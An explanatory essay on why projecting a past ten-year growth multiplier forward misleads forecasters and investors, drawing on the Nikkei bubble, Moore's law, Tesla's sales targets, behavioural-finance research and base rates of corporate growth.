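# Why extrapolating a growth multiplier misleads forecasters and investors over a decade

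## What does it mean to extrapolate a growth multiplier, and why does a decade magnify the error?

A growth multiplier is the ratio of a quantity's later value to its earlier value over a stated period. A company whose yearly sales rise from $10 million to $60 million in ten years has grown 6x, and anyone who expects the next ten years to repeat the last will forecast $360 million. This is naive extrapolation, in which the forecaster assumes that a past growth rate will continue unchanged, without asking how often such rates last or what produces them. Investors do it with share prices, executives with sales targets, and engineers with the cost and performance of machines. It sometimes works, but over ten years a modest error in the yearly rate compounds into a very large error in the final value.

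The Nikkei 225, Japan's best-known share index, rose from 6,569 at the end of 1979 to 38,916 at the end of 1989, a multiplier of 5.9x. The Asahi newspaper reported at the time that market players expected 45,000 within a year, according to a January 1997 Associated Press story. Ryuta Otsuka, an equity strategist quoted in The Borneo Post's *Japan's bubble distant memory 20 years later* (2009), remembered a general belief that the index would get to 100,000 "sooner or later". Both forecasts were in line with the previous decade's growth. Reaching 45,000 required a rise of 16%, less than the decade's yearly average of 19.5%, and at that average the index would have passed 100,000 in the spring of 1995.

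The Nikkei index ended 1990 at 23,848.71, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stock Prices in Tokyo Close Out '90 on Downside* (1990). If it had grown by the same multiple in the 1990s as in the 1980s, it would have reached about 230,000 by the end of 1999, but it was below 19,000. It took 34 years and two months to beat its 1989 record, in February 2024, according to *Nikkei Index Sets First Record High Since 1989* (2024).

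Not everyone in Tokyo was extrapolating naively, and a share price can reflect an extrapolation that many shareholders do not believe. *The Japanese Bubble* (Barsky 2009) cites survey evidence that most Japanese institutional investors in late 1989 did not think the index was overvalued. Barsky calls that belief partly defensible, since real interest rates had fallen and economic growth had picked up. In Barsky's account, a subset of investors decided that high growth would continue indefinitely, and they set the price because pessimists had trouble betting against it. *Speculative Behavior in the Stock Markets*, which used questionnaires from 1989 and 1990, found that most institutional investors expected the trend to reverse and hoped to get out in time.

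The classic extrapolation of 2x in one year went much better. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical integrated circuit had been doubling roughly every year. Moore had five data points, according to EEJournal, and expected the rate to stay "nearly constant for at least 10 years", as quoted in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*. That gave 65,000 components by 1975, the number at the head of Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015) counts nine doublings in that decade instead of ten. At a 1975 conference, Moore used newer data to cut the future rate to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Keeping the old rate for a second decade would have given a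 forecast of 1,024x, where the revised rate gives 32x.

### Converting between multipliers, yearly rates and doubling times

The compound annual growth rate is the constant yearly rate that would produce a given multiplier. If M is the multiplier, T the number of years and g the yearly rate, then M = (1 + g)^T, so g = M^(1/T) − 1. Growth of 6x in ten years is a rate of 19.6% a year, since the tenth root of 6 is 1.196. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), so a quantity growing at that rate doubles every 3.9 years. A quantity that doubles every year has a growth rate of 100% and grows 2^10, or 1,024x, in ten years.

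A common mistake in converting a ten-year multiplier to an annual rate is to divide the percentage increase by ten instead of taking the tenth root of the multiplier. A 6x rise is a 500% increase, which looks like 50% a year, but growing 50% a year for ten years gives 58x. Elon Musk repeatedly named 50% a year as the average growth rate for Tesla's vehicle sales in the 2020s, according to CleanTechnica's *This Is How Far Tesla Is Behind Its 2020s Growth Target* (2025). Stating that target as 58x in ten years makes it much easier to ask where all the buyers would come from.

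The compound rate depends only on the first and last values, so it hides the variation between them. The Nikkei's compound rate for the 1980s was 19.5%, but its yearly gains ranged from 4% in 1982 to 43% in 1986. The rate also depends heavily on the end date. For growth measured from the end of 1979, moving the end date from the end of 1989 to the end of 1990 lowers the multiplier from 5.9x to 3.6x and the compound rate from 19.5% to 12.4%.

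### Why the chart looks so convincing

On an ordinary chart, where equal heights stand for equal amounts, constant growth makes a curve that gets steeper and steeper. On a logarithmic chart, equal heights stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 500 to 1,000. Constant growth makes a straight line on this chart, because the logarithm of the value after T years is the logarithm of the starting value plus T × log(1 + g), where g is the annual growth rate. The slope of the line depends only on g. Moore drew his 1965 chart on a logarithmic scale.

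People easily extend a straight line, as experiments with epidemic charts show. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an invented outbreak and asked for the number of cases on day 30. Estimates from ordinary charts were too low, while those from logarithmic charts were nearly correct for growth of about 31% a day. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on students, who also guessed too low from the ordinary chart but guessed too high from the logarithmic one. The logarithmic chart therefore corrects the mistake of treating exponential growth as if it added a fixed amount each day, but it doesn't help people judge whether the growth will continue. The volunteers never had to judge this, because the researchers had designed the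 growth to continue in both experiments. A logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling, also starts out as a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart.

Logarithmic charts also make a miss look smaller. Moore said the nine doublings "still followed pretty well along the curve", and on the chart they did, since the line ended one step short of ten. That missing doubling left the number of components at half the forecast.

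### How the error compounds

Suppose the true rate is g and a forecaster is slightly wrong about it. Differentiating M = (1 + g)^T with respect to g and dividing by M gives the proportional error in the final multiplier:

error in M (as a share of M) ≈ T / (1 + g) × error in g

With growth near 20% a year and a ten-year horizon, T / (1 + g) is 10 / 1.2, or about 8.3, so each percentage point of error in the yearly rate changes the final multiplier by about 8%. To get the ten-year multiplier to within 10%, a forecaster must know the average growth rate of the coming decade to within 1.2 points.

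The approximation holds for small errors. For large ones, the exact ratio of forecast to outcome, which is the ratio of the two yearly factors raised to the power T, grows faster than the approximation suggests.

| Years ahead | 20% a year assumed | 10% a year actual | Forecast too high by | 2x a year assumed | 1.5x a year actual | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20x | 1.10x | 1.09 times | 2x | 1.5x | 1.33 times |
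| 3 | 1.73x | 1.33x | 1.30 times | 8x | 3.4x | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 6.2x | 2.6x | 2.4 times | 1,024x | 58x | 18 times |

After one year, the forecast on the left is 9% too high, an error that normal year-to-year variation could easily hide. After ten years, it is too high by a factor of 2.4. On the right, the actual growth of 1.5x a year would be very fast for almost anything, yet the ten-year forecast is still too high by a factor of 18. Someone who assumes 1.5x when the actual growth is 2x ends up too low by the same factor.

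All this treats the true rate as constant, when real growth also jumps about from year to year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out what the jumps add, using the unit costs of technologies. In their model the logarithm of the cost moves each year by a steady trend plus a random shock, and the shocks pile up over time. A forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. Measured in units of the estimated yearly variance, the expected squared error of that forecast is

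(m − 1) / (m − 3) × (τ + τ² / m)

The τ inside the bracket comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend. With m = 5, the value in most of their tests, the misjudged trend accounts for one-sixth of the squared error one year out and two-thirds of it ten years out. The typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one.

The cost per unit of transistors, for example, fell by about 39% a year on average, with yearly scatter of 0.24 in logarithmic terms. With that scatter, the formula gives a typical miss by a factor of 1.45 after one year and 6.4 after ten. If a forecaster had 30 yearly changes to go on instead of five, the ten-year figure would fall to about 2.5, provided the trend had not shifted in the meantime. These figures are, if anything, too low, because the formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, and Farmer and Lafond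 found that surprises tend to carry over. They also found the largest scatter in the technologies that improved fastest, which are the ones people are most tempted to extrapolate.

### Sales, share prices and unit costs

The same formula covers any quantity, but what stands behind the growth rate differs a great deal from one kind of quantity to another.

Sales are a flow, an amount per year that a company has to earn afresh each year. To grow by 50%, a carmaker must sell as many cars as last year and then find half as many buyers again. Tesla's goal in 2020 was 20 million vehicles a year by the end of the decade, twice what Toyota sells, and Fortune (2024) noticed that the company's 2023 impact report no longer mentioned it. Deliveries peaked at about 1.81 million in 2023 and slipped to 1.79 million in 2024, by EVMagz's figures. Growth of 50% a year from the peak would have meant 4.1 million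 in 2025. Tesla delivered 1.64 million, CBT News' *Tesla posts second consecutive annual delivery decline in 2025* reported, 8.6% fewer than the year before. To reach 20 million by 2030 from there, sales would have to grow by 65% a year. (Musk's figures were targets, which a company may set high on purpose. An investor who put them into a valuation was still forecasting.)

A share price works differently because it already contains a forecast. Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd (2016), in *The Base Rate Book*, compare investing to betting on horses, where the odds already reflect what the crowd expects and a bettor gains only by finding odds that are wrong. A company can grow quickly while its shares do badly if buyers had paid for even faster growth. Share prices can also rise much faster than earnings. Between 1984 and 1989 the Nikkei rose 3.4x, while the ratio of prices to company earnings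 went from 37.9 to 70.9. Investors paying more for each yen of earnings accounted for a factor of about 1.9, and earnings growth for only about 1.8. Extrapolating the whole 3.4x assumes that investors will keep paying more and more per yen of earnings.

Share prices also magnify errors in expected growth. Barsky uses the Gordon formula, which values a share at its dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the dividend growth they expect. In 1989 Japanese dividends were as low as half a percent of the share price, so the formula implies a gap of half a percentage point. If investors lower their expected growth rate by half a point, the gap doubles and the value halves.

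Technical measures, such as the cost of a watt of solar capacity, have the best record of steady trends. Know-how usually carries over from year to year, so each improvement builds on the last, whereas demand for cars can fall back. Solar modules have become about 10% cheaper a year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond conclude from 53 technologies that long-run cost trends tend to be consistent enough to forecast from, with wide error bars. However, they started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, which may make the method look more reliable than it is. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which emerged at about the same time as solar power and became two or three times more expensive.

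### Base rates and regression to the mean

A forecaster who doubts that a growth rate will last usually starts instead from the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a group of comparable past cases. Mauboussin and colleagues give mergers as an example. About 60% of them have failed to create value for the buyer, so someone who knows nothing else about a merger should start from a 40% chance of success, however optimistic the executives are.

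A reference class is the group of comparable cases, and choosing one takes judgment. Mergers paid for in cash have tended to do better than those paid for in shares, so past cash mergers are a closer match for a cash deal than mergers in general. But there are fewer of them, which makes their base rate less reliable. The choice matters just as much for growth, because growing 6x in ten years is rare among large companies and much less rare among small ones.

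Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme results to be followed by results closer to the average. Suppose a student has learned 80 of the 100 facts a teacher set, and the teacher tests 20 of them at random. If the student scores 90%, the best forecast for the next such test is 80%, because the extra ten points were luck. The score can fall without anything going wrong. The pattern also holds backward in time. Tall sons have fathers who are on average closer to ordinary height, just as tall fathers have sons who are. Causes such as competition can make a company's fast growth fade more quickly, but some of the fade would occur without them.

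How far to pull a forecast back depends on how closely one period's results track the next. Mauboussin and colleagues use this rule:

estimate = group average + r × (observed result − group average)

Here r is the correlation between successive results, from 0 (all luck) to 1 (perfect persistence). For fathers' and sons' heights it is 0.5, so a 76-inch father in a population averaging 70 inches should expect a 73-inch son. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has grown 19.6% a year for a decade, comparable companies average 6%, and r is 0.3. Its expected growth over the next decade is 6 + 0.3 × (19.6 − 6), or about 10% a year, which multiplies its size by 2.6 instead of by 6 again.

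## Why do people expect a multiplier to repeat?

Anyone who forecasts growth of 19.6% a year for the next decade because the last decade brought 19.6% is in effect setting r to 1 in the regression rule, as if none of the past growth were luck. Few people would defend that assumption if asked directly, but the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1973) found in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that people make it even when they know the evidence is poor.

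In one experiment, three groups saw the same ten percentile scores and predicted the grade point average of the student behind each score. One group was told that the scores were class rankings by grade point average, so they only had to convert one scale to another. Another group was told that the scores came from a test of mental concentration, and that the same person's results could vary with sleep and mood. Such a weak clue calls for predictions closer to the average, but this group's predictions were almost as spread out as the first group's, with a standard deviation of 0.87 grade points against 0.91. The third group, told that the scores came from a test of sense of humor, made predictions closer to the average, but still not close enough.

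Kahneman and Tversky explain this by representativeness, the habit of predicting whatever outcome most resembles the evidence. A high score on a concentration test resembles high grades just as much when the test is unreliable. Similarly, a company that has grown 6x resembles one that will grow 6x again, however much of its past growth was luck.

People ignore base rates for the same reason. Kahneman and Tversky described a fictional student, Tom W., as orderly and intelligent, with a liking for corny puns and little feeling for other people. They asked 114 psychology graduate students to rank nine fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education, although another group had estimated that computer science had 7% of all graduate students and humanities and education had 20%. The students also had little faith in the kind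 of test behind the description, and expected predictions based on such tests to be right 23% of the time. In a follow-up study, when the researchers said nothing about a student, the rankings followed the base rates. So people knew the base rates but ignored them once they had a description of a particular person. A ten-year growth record also describes a particular case, so it can lead forecasters to ignore base rates.

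### What investors and home buyers expect

Unlike students guessing about invented people, investors have something at stake, but they too show extrapolative expectations, which are beliefs about the future that rise with recent growth or returns by more than the evidence warrants. *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compares six American surveys that together cover 1963 to 2011, including Gallup polls of individual investors, a quarterly survey of more than 200 chief financial officers and a running tally of over 120 investment newsletters.

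In the Gallup data, the stock market's return over the previous 12 months accounts for 61% of the variation in how optimistic investors were about the next 12. It accounts for only 19% in the newsletters, 13% among the financial officers and almost nothing in a survey by the economist Robert Shiller. Converted into percentage returns, the expectations of Gallup's investors peaked at 14.3% in January 2000, two months before the market did, and bottomed out at 3.9% in February 2009, a month before prices stopped falling. High expectations tended to precede low returns in all six surveys, though the relation is statistically clear in only two.

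Some economists distrust surveys like these, arguing that answers depend on the wording and that respondents may mean something else by "return". Greenwood and Shleifer reply that investors acted on their answers, since money flowed into stock funds when Gallup's respondents were optimistic (the correlation is 0.69). The chief financial officers surveyed also presumably know what a market return is.

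The evidence above covers forecasts of about a year. The best evidence on ten-year forecasts comes from housing. *What Have They Been Thinking?* (Case, Shiller and Thompson, 2012) reports a mail survey of recent home buyers in four American counties, run in 1988 and every year from 2003, which had 4,996 replies by 2012. Buyers estimated how much their home's value would change over the next 12 months and, on average, each year over the next ten years.

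Home buyers in Orange County, California, expected prices to rise by about 9% in 2003, but prices rose by 31%. *What Have They Been Thinking?* (Shiller and Thompson, 2022) reports that in 2004 the average buyer there expected prices to rise by 13.3% a year for the next ten years. (The 2012 paper that it updates gave 17.4%, before a correction for people who seemed to have misread the question.) The 13.3% forecast almost exactly matched growth between 1996 and 2004, when prices in the Los Angeles area, which includes Orange County, rose by 13.2% a year.

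Here is how each year's Orange County buyers did, using the corrected forecasts and the Los Angeles price index:

| Survey year | Expected growth a year | Ten-year multiplier at that rate | Actual ten-year multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 10.4% | 2.7x | 1.3x |
| 2004 | 13.3% | 3.5x | 1.1x |
| 2005 | 10.4% | 2.7x | 1.0x |
| 2006 | 8.1% | 2.2x | 0.9x |
| 2007 | 7.6% | 2.1x | 1.0x |
| 2008 | 9.0% | 2.4x | 1.4x |
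| 2009 | 6.3% | 1.8x | 1.8x |
| 2010 | 6.0% | 1.8x | 1.7x |
| 2011 | 7.1% | 2.0x | 2.0x |

The decades overlap, and each year's figure rests on very roughly a hundred replies, so the results amount to much less than nine separate tests. Still, they don't fit the idea that people simply project whatever just happened. Buyers in 2009 to 2011 had seen prices fall by about 40% but still expected them to rise 6% or 7% a year, which turned out to be about right. Case and colleagues suggest that long-run expectations had formed over many decades in which house prices more or less always rose. If so, a boom adds to an optimism that a crash only partly removes. Forecasts also matched past growth less closely outside California. In Middlesex County, near Boston, buyers in 2004 expected 8.7% a year after eight years of growth at about 11%.

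### The growth that share prices assume

In *Contrarian Investment, Extrapolation, and Risk*, Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) inferred from share prices how much growth investors expected. They sorted American shares from 1968 to 1990 by past sales growth and by cash flow per dollar of share price. Glamour shares had grown quickly and had high prices relative to cash flow, while value shares had grown slowly and had low prices relative to cash flow.

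To get from prices to expected growth they rearranged the Gordon formula, which Barsky had applied to Japanese shares, and put cash flow in place of dividends:

C / P = k − g

Here C is cash flow, P is the share price, k is the return investors require and g is the growth they expect. If two shares have the same k, the difference between their cash flow yields (C / P) equals the difference in their expected growth.

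The cash flow of glamour companies had been growing 15.8 percentage points a year faster than that of value companies. Share prices implied a future gap of 19.9 points, but over the next five years it was 2.7 points. The 19.9 is only a rough gauge, because the formula assumes that growth continues at one rate for ever, which is impossible with a gap that large. Investors were right that glamour companies would grow faster, and for the first year or so they did so noticeably by several measures, but investors overestimated how long this would last. Over five years, value shares returned 8.7 points a year more than glamour shares, after an adjustment for company size.

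The economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French argued instead that value shares are riskier and their higher returns are the reward for bearing that risk. That would also make the growth calculation unreliable, because if investors require a lower return on glamour shares, k is smaller and the cash flow yield can be low without anybody expecting spectacular growth. Lakonishok and colleagues therefore checked recessions and market slumps, when risky shares should do worst. Over longer periods value shares almost always beat glamour shares, and they did particularly well in bad times. That is good evidence that ordinary kinds of risk don't explain the higher returns, but it can't rule out the risk of a rare disaster that didn't happen in those two decades.

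### Diagnostic expectations

With written forecasts, researchers don't have to infer expected growth from a stock price. In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019) used stock analysts' published long-term growth forecasts for individual companies and expressed representativeness as a formula.

In their model, x is the logarithm of a company's earnings per share and f is its underlying earning power, which nobody can observe:

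x(t) = b × x(t−1) + f(t) + ε(t)

f(t) = a × f(t−1) + η(t)

The numbers a and b, between 0 and 1, set how much carries over from one period to the next. The term ε is temporary luck, such as a one-off order, and η is a lasting change in the business. An analyst who sees a jump in earnings has to guess how much of it is ε and how much is η.

A rational analyst begins with the old estimate of earning power, F(t−1), and works out the surprise, meaning the part of the new earnings figure that the old estimate didn't predict:

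S(t) = x(t) − b × x(t−1) − a × F(t−1)

The new estimate moves part of the way toward the surprise:

F(t) = a × F(t−1) + K × S(t)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when surprises usually reflect lasting change. It plays the same role as r in the regression rule.

In the model, representativeness distorts the probabilities an analyst assigns to each type of company. Suppose strong earnings raise the chance that a young company is the next Google from 0.1% to 0.5%. The chance is still small, but the fivefold increase makes "the next Google" the type that comes to mind. The analyst multiplies the true probability of each type by (probability with the news / probability without the news)^θ, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The number θ measures the strength of the distortion. With θ at 0.9, the analyst treats the 0.5% chance as about 2%.

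The model assumes that beliefs about earning power follow a bell curve, and that the curve is equally wide with the news and without it. Multiplying by the ratio then leaves the width alone and pushes the center further in the direction of the news, by θ times the distance it had already moved. The whole distortion therefore reduces to one extra factor:

F(t) = a × F(t−1) + (1 + θ) × K × S(t)

Here F(t−1) is still the rational estimate from the previous period. If θ is 0, the analyst is rational. Bordalo and colleagues estimated θ at 0.90 and K at about 0.76, which makes the combined factor 1.44. When earnings come in 10% above expectations, a rational analyst raises the estimate of lasting earning power by about 7.6%, while the analyst in the model raises it by about 14.4%, more than the surprise. Bordalo and colleagues call such beliefs diagnostic expectations. The forecasts move in the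 right direction but too far, and they come back down when the good news stops, even if no bad news arrives.

To test this, they sorted companies every December from 1981 to 2015 into ten groups by forecast growth in earnings per share, with about 236 companies in each group. For the top group, analysts forecast growth of about 39% a year, but actual growth over the next five years averaged 11% a year. Over five years, 39% annual growth multiplies earnings per share by 5.2, and 11% multiplies them by 1.7. The 11% probably overstates the group's growth, because it leaves out companies that were losing money at either end of the period. All other companies grew 8% a year on average, so analysts were right that the top group would grow faster, and it did contain a disproportionate share of the companies that later grew exceptionally fast. In the year after the sorting, shares in the top group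 returned 3%, and shares in the group with the lowest forecasts returned 15%.

Changes in the forecasts give a more direct sign of overreaction. If analysts used news correctly, their past revisions would not predict whether a forecast was too high. But for every 10 points by which analysts had raised a company's growth forecast over three years, its growth over the next three years fell about 3 points further short of the forecast. Revisions made within a single year did not clearly predict these three-year errors.

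The estimate of θ uses only earnings and forecasts, so share returns provide an independent check. The model produces a return gap of 8.6 points between the bottom and top groups, against 12 in the data. It does worse on the forecasts, giving 22.5% a year for the top group, where analysts forecast 39%. It also implies that analysts should be too pessimistic about the bottom companies, but they were too optimistic about those too. *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument from individual companies to the whole stock market.

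Laboratory evidence suggests that people expect a multiplier to repeat partly because they overreact to recent results. *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) reports a large randomized experiment in which people forecast computer-generated series whose rules never changed, so the researchers could calculate the correct forecast. Participants gave too much weight to the latest observation. They overreacted most at longer horizons and in series where little carries over from one period to the next. Both conditions apply to forecasting a company's growth over ten years, because the horizon is long and little of one year's growth rate carries over to the next.

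In a diagnostic model, forecasters exaggerate only what really persists, so overreaction should vanish when nothing carries over. In the experiment, overreaction was instead stronger where persistence was lower. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021) had already remarked in an earlier draft that the usual models of expectations do not easily account for this pattern. People may have a rough sense of how much things generally persist and apply it everywhere, which would cause the largest errors where true persistence is low. On this evidence, overreaction is better established than the diagnostic model's equation for it.

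### Underestimating the curve while trusting the multiplier

It seems odd that people expect too much of exponential growth, because in experiments they tend to underestimate where steady exponential growth will lead. Wagenaar and Sagaria documented this tendency, known as exponential growth bias, in 1975, and Stango and Zinman connected it with household finances in 2009. The volunteers who guessed too low from an ordinary epidemic chart, in the experiment by Hutzler and colleagues, showed the same bias.

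The two findings are compatible because a compounding experiment, like the epidemic charts, tests only arithmetic, while forecasting a company's growth also requires judging whether it will last. A forecaster can underestimate the effect of compounding and still be too optimistic about the growth's chances of lasting.

Home buyers have both overestimated future price growth and underestimated compounding. In 2013, Shiller and Thompson analyzed answers from 232 buyers about the yearly rise they expected and the total rise they expected over ten years. With compounding, the total should be more than ten times the yearly figure, but the typical total was only 6.1 times as large, and only one buyer mentioned compounding. About 22% gave the same number for both, probably because they misunderstood the question, which lowers the ratio. If Orange County buyers in 2004 calculated the same way, their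 expected 13.3% a year implied a ten-year rise of about 81%, or 1.8x, instead of the 3.5x that compounding gives. Actual growth was 1.1x. Their arithmetic error would have offset about half of their overestimate, but their forecast would still have been far too high.

A quoted multiplier removes even that protection, because the compounding is already done. Suppose a company's sales rose from $10 million to $60 million in ten years. A person who hears "19.6% a year" and adds the yearly rates instead of compounding them will expect sales to rise another 196%, to about $178 million. The same person, hearing "6x in ten years", will multiply by six and expect $360 million. With the illustrative r of 0.3, the regression rule gave a multiplier of 2.6, or about $156 million. Adding instead of compounding therefore nearly offsets the mistake of expecting the growth to repeat, but only when the person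 hears the yearly rate. Measuring how much this matters in practice would require an experiment comparing the two wordings.

Exponential growth bias can also do harm when the trend is real. Someone who heard in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, but assumed it would rise by the same amount each year, would have expected about 11 times as many by 1975. Ten doublings would have produced 1,024 times as many, and the nine that chipmakers achieved produced 512 times as many.

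### Incentives and rational learning

Some large multipliers come from people with a reason to publish them. A chief executive's growth target can attract investors and staff, and a stock analyst's employer may want business from the companies the analyst covers. Bordalo and colleagues note that earlier research usually blames analysts' optimism on distorted incentives. Incentives could well explain why the forecasts were too high even for the least promising companies, which θ can't explain.

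If incentives fully explained analysts' forecasts, investors who understood those incentives would discount the forecasts and not be disappointed later. Bordalo and colleagues measured share returns in the three days around each quarterly earnings report. Companies with the highest growth forecasts had mostly done well around these reports in the years before they joined that group, and they did poorly afterward. So investors seem to have believed something close to what the analysts were publishing. Incentives are also a poor explanation for overreaction in laboratory experiments, where participants have no shares to sell.

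The more serious objection to the psychological account is that forecasters may have been learning as well as anyone could. A rational analyst also raises the forecast after fast growth, since K is above zero, and will sometimes be badly wrong. Orange County buyers in 2004 had seen eight years of growth at 13%, and Case and colleagues call the long-run expectations of that time "not unreasonable" given the record. Hindsight makes this harder to judge, because a researcher with 35 years of data knows how quickly fast growth has faded on average, which an analyst in 1985 did not know. Pástor and Veronesi have built models in which investors reason correctly about uncertain companies and share returns still look predictable afterward.

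It is often impossible to tell the two accounts apart from a single boom. Repeated forecasts are more informative, because honest mistakes should average out over many companies and years. The top group held more than 200 companies a year, and its earnings fell far short of forecast. The gap in returns also appears when Bordalo and colleagues split their sample into shorter periods, so it wasn't only a beginner's error of the 1980s. They discuss Veronesi's suggestion that rational investors might be learning about earnings and the return they should require at the same time. That could make share returns predictable, but it would not explain why the forecast errors were predictable too. An analyst in 2010 who forecast 39% a year had three decades of similar forecasts to check.

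## How often does fast growth last ten years?

Among large companies, sales grow 6x in a decade about one time in 22. Mauboussin and colleagues measured inflation-adjusted sales growth for the world's 1,000 largest companies by market value in each year from 1950 to 2015, including those that later disappeared. Sales grew more than 20% a year in 1,852 (4.4%) of the 41,645 ten-year periods in their data, which multiplies sales by at least 6.2. The median growth rate was 4.9% a year, or 1.6x in ten years. Sales shrank in 7,041 periods (17%), so they were nearly four times as likely to shrink as to grow 6x.

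Most people quote growth without taking out inflation, which makes 6x easier to reach. If prices rise 4% a year, growth of 19.6% a year comes to 15% after inflation, and 9% of the periods beat that. (Both percentages are a little too high, because only a company that lasts ten years has a ten-year growth rate.)

### Company size

The odds fall steeply as companies get bigger. Sales in this table are in 2015 dollars, and the companies in the last row are also counted in the row above.

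| Sales at the start | Ten-year periods | Median growth a year | Grew more than 20% a year | Shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $325 million | 5,740 | 9.8% | 18% | 5% |
| $700 million to $1.25 billion | 4,429 | 5.7% | 3.6% | 13% |
| $2 to 3 billion | 3,659 | 4.5% | 2.1% | 15% |
| $4.5 to 7 billion | 3,898 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 21% |
| $12 to 25 billion | 3,909 | 2.7% | 0.8% | 28% |
| Over $25 billion | 2,886 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 36% |
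| Over $50 billion | 1,099 | 1.1% | none | 41% |

The 18% in the top row describes small companies with very expensive shares, because a company with less than $325 million in sales gets into the world's top 1,000 by market value only if investors already expect a lot from it. Small companies in general probably do worse. The companies in the top row also produced 122 of the 133 periods with growth above 45% a year. In 2015, Musk said he hoped to grow Tesla's sales, then about $6 billion, by 50% a year for a decade. No company of that size in the data had reached 35% a year over a decade.

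A company that grows sixfold becomes less likely to do it again, because fast growth is rarer among larger companies. Suppose its sales rise from $1 billion to $6 billion. About 3.6% of companies its starting size grow more than 20% a year for the next ten years, but only 1.5% of companies its final size do. Its chance of doing so twice in a row is about one in 1,800, assuming the first decade's growth affects the second's only through the change in size.

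Past growth should affect a ten-year forecast, but not by much. Mauboussin and colleagues estimate r, the correlation in the regression rule, at 0.30 for sales growth from one year to the next, 0.17 between successive three-year periods and 0.19 between successive five-year periods. For the company in the earlier example that had grown 19.6% a year, lowering r from 0.30 to 0.19 cuts the forecast for the next decade from 2.6x to 2.3x. For horizons of three years or more, they suggest starting from the median and looking for reasons to move away from it.

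### Streaks of good years

A company can owe its ten-year multiplier to one or two exceptional years. People who pay a high price for growth usually expect it to be steadier, so Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003) tested whether good years come in streaks in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*. They used companies on the main American stock markets from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 in an average year.

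For their runs test, they marked every company each year as above or below that year's median growth rate. A run is an unbroken string of years above the median. If one year's growth were unrelated to the next year's, each year would be a coin toss, and the share of companies with a run of n years would be 0.5^n. They did this separately for sales, operating income (profit before depreciation, interest and tax) and net earnings (what remains for shareholders).

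| Years in a row above the median | Sales | Operating income | Net earnings | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Of the 1,265 companies that survived, only 11 had above-median sales growth every year for ten years, though that was about nine times as many as luck would produce. Two companies did the same in net earnings, where luck alone would have produced one. Even Microsoft was not among them, because its earnings growth in 1994 fell just short of the median.

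Many investors would accept a couple of bad years, so Chan and colleagues also counted companies that beat the median in exactly eight years out of ten. Chance alone would produce 4.4%. The actual share was 10% for sales and 4.8% for earnings.

A company's past growth helps predict its sales growth but not its earnings growth. Companies whose sales growth had beaten the median three years in a row did so again in each of the next three years 22.8% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. For net earnings the figure was 12.5%, the same as chance. Among technology and drug companies, which many people expect to keep growing fast, 4.1% had above-median earnings growth five years in a row. That was 14 companies, where chance would have given 10.

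Chan and colleagues suggest that sales growth can persist when profit growth doesn't because shifts in what customers want tend to last for years, and because a company can keep its sales climbing by opening stores, entering new markets or offering easier credit. Some managers also chase market share whether or not it is profitable. All of this can reduce the profit margin. If a company raises sales by 20% through discounts that cut its margin from 10% to 8.5%, its profit rises by only 2%. High profits also attract competitors, who push them down. Internet companies in the late 1990s were an extreme case, with sales soaring while losses mounted.

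I think the earnings result somewhat overstates how random business is, because net earnings include one-off gains and losses. A write-off lowers one year's earnings, which can break a streak at a company whose underlying business is growing steadily, and it inflates the next year's growth. Operating income is less erratic and shows slightly longer streaks, but the difference from chance is still small. In an average year, 67 companies had a five-year run, compared with an expected 57.

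The pattern has mostly held up since. The Ben Graham Centre for Value Investing's *Persistence and Predictability of Growth* (2026), a presentation by the fund manager Verdad, repeats the test on American shares from 1997 to 2022. Five-year runs occurred for 5.9% of companies in sales and 4.7% in pre-tax profit. In Europe and Japan the figures were 4.5% and 3.8%. Verdad buys cheap, unfashionable companies, so it has an interest in finding that growth doesn't last. But it found American profit runs about 50% more common than chance would predict, whereas Chan and colleagues had found no excess in net earnings.

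### Picking the winners in advance

Chan and colleagues found that the top tenth of companies increased their earnings per share by more than 20% a year over ten years. This measure is more generous than the one for sales because it includes inflation and assumes that shareholders reinvest their dividends. But an investor has to identify these companies in advance, and at some share prices has to pick the very best of them.

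Take a share that costs 100 times next year's expected earnings, as shares worth about 12% of the American market did at the end of 1999. Suppose that in ten years investors will pay a more normal 20 times earnings, and that the buyer wants a return of 10% a year. If E is earnings today and g their yearly growth, then

20 × E × (1 + g)^10 = 100 × E × 1.1^10

To justify the price, earnings have to grow 13-fold in ten years, or 29.2% a year. Only about one company in 20 grew that fast. At 14.7% a year, which is fast enough to rank in the top quarter of companies, the price would make sense only if the price-to-earnings ratio took 38 years to fall to 20.

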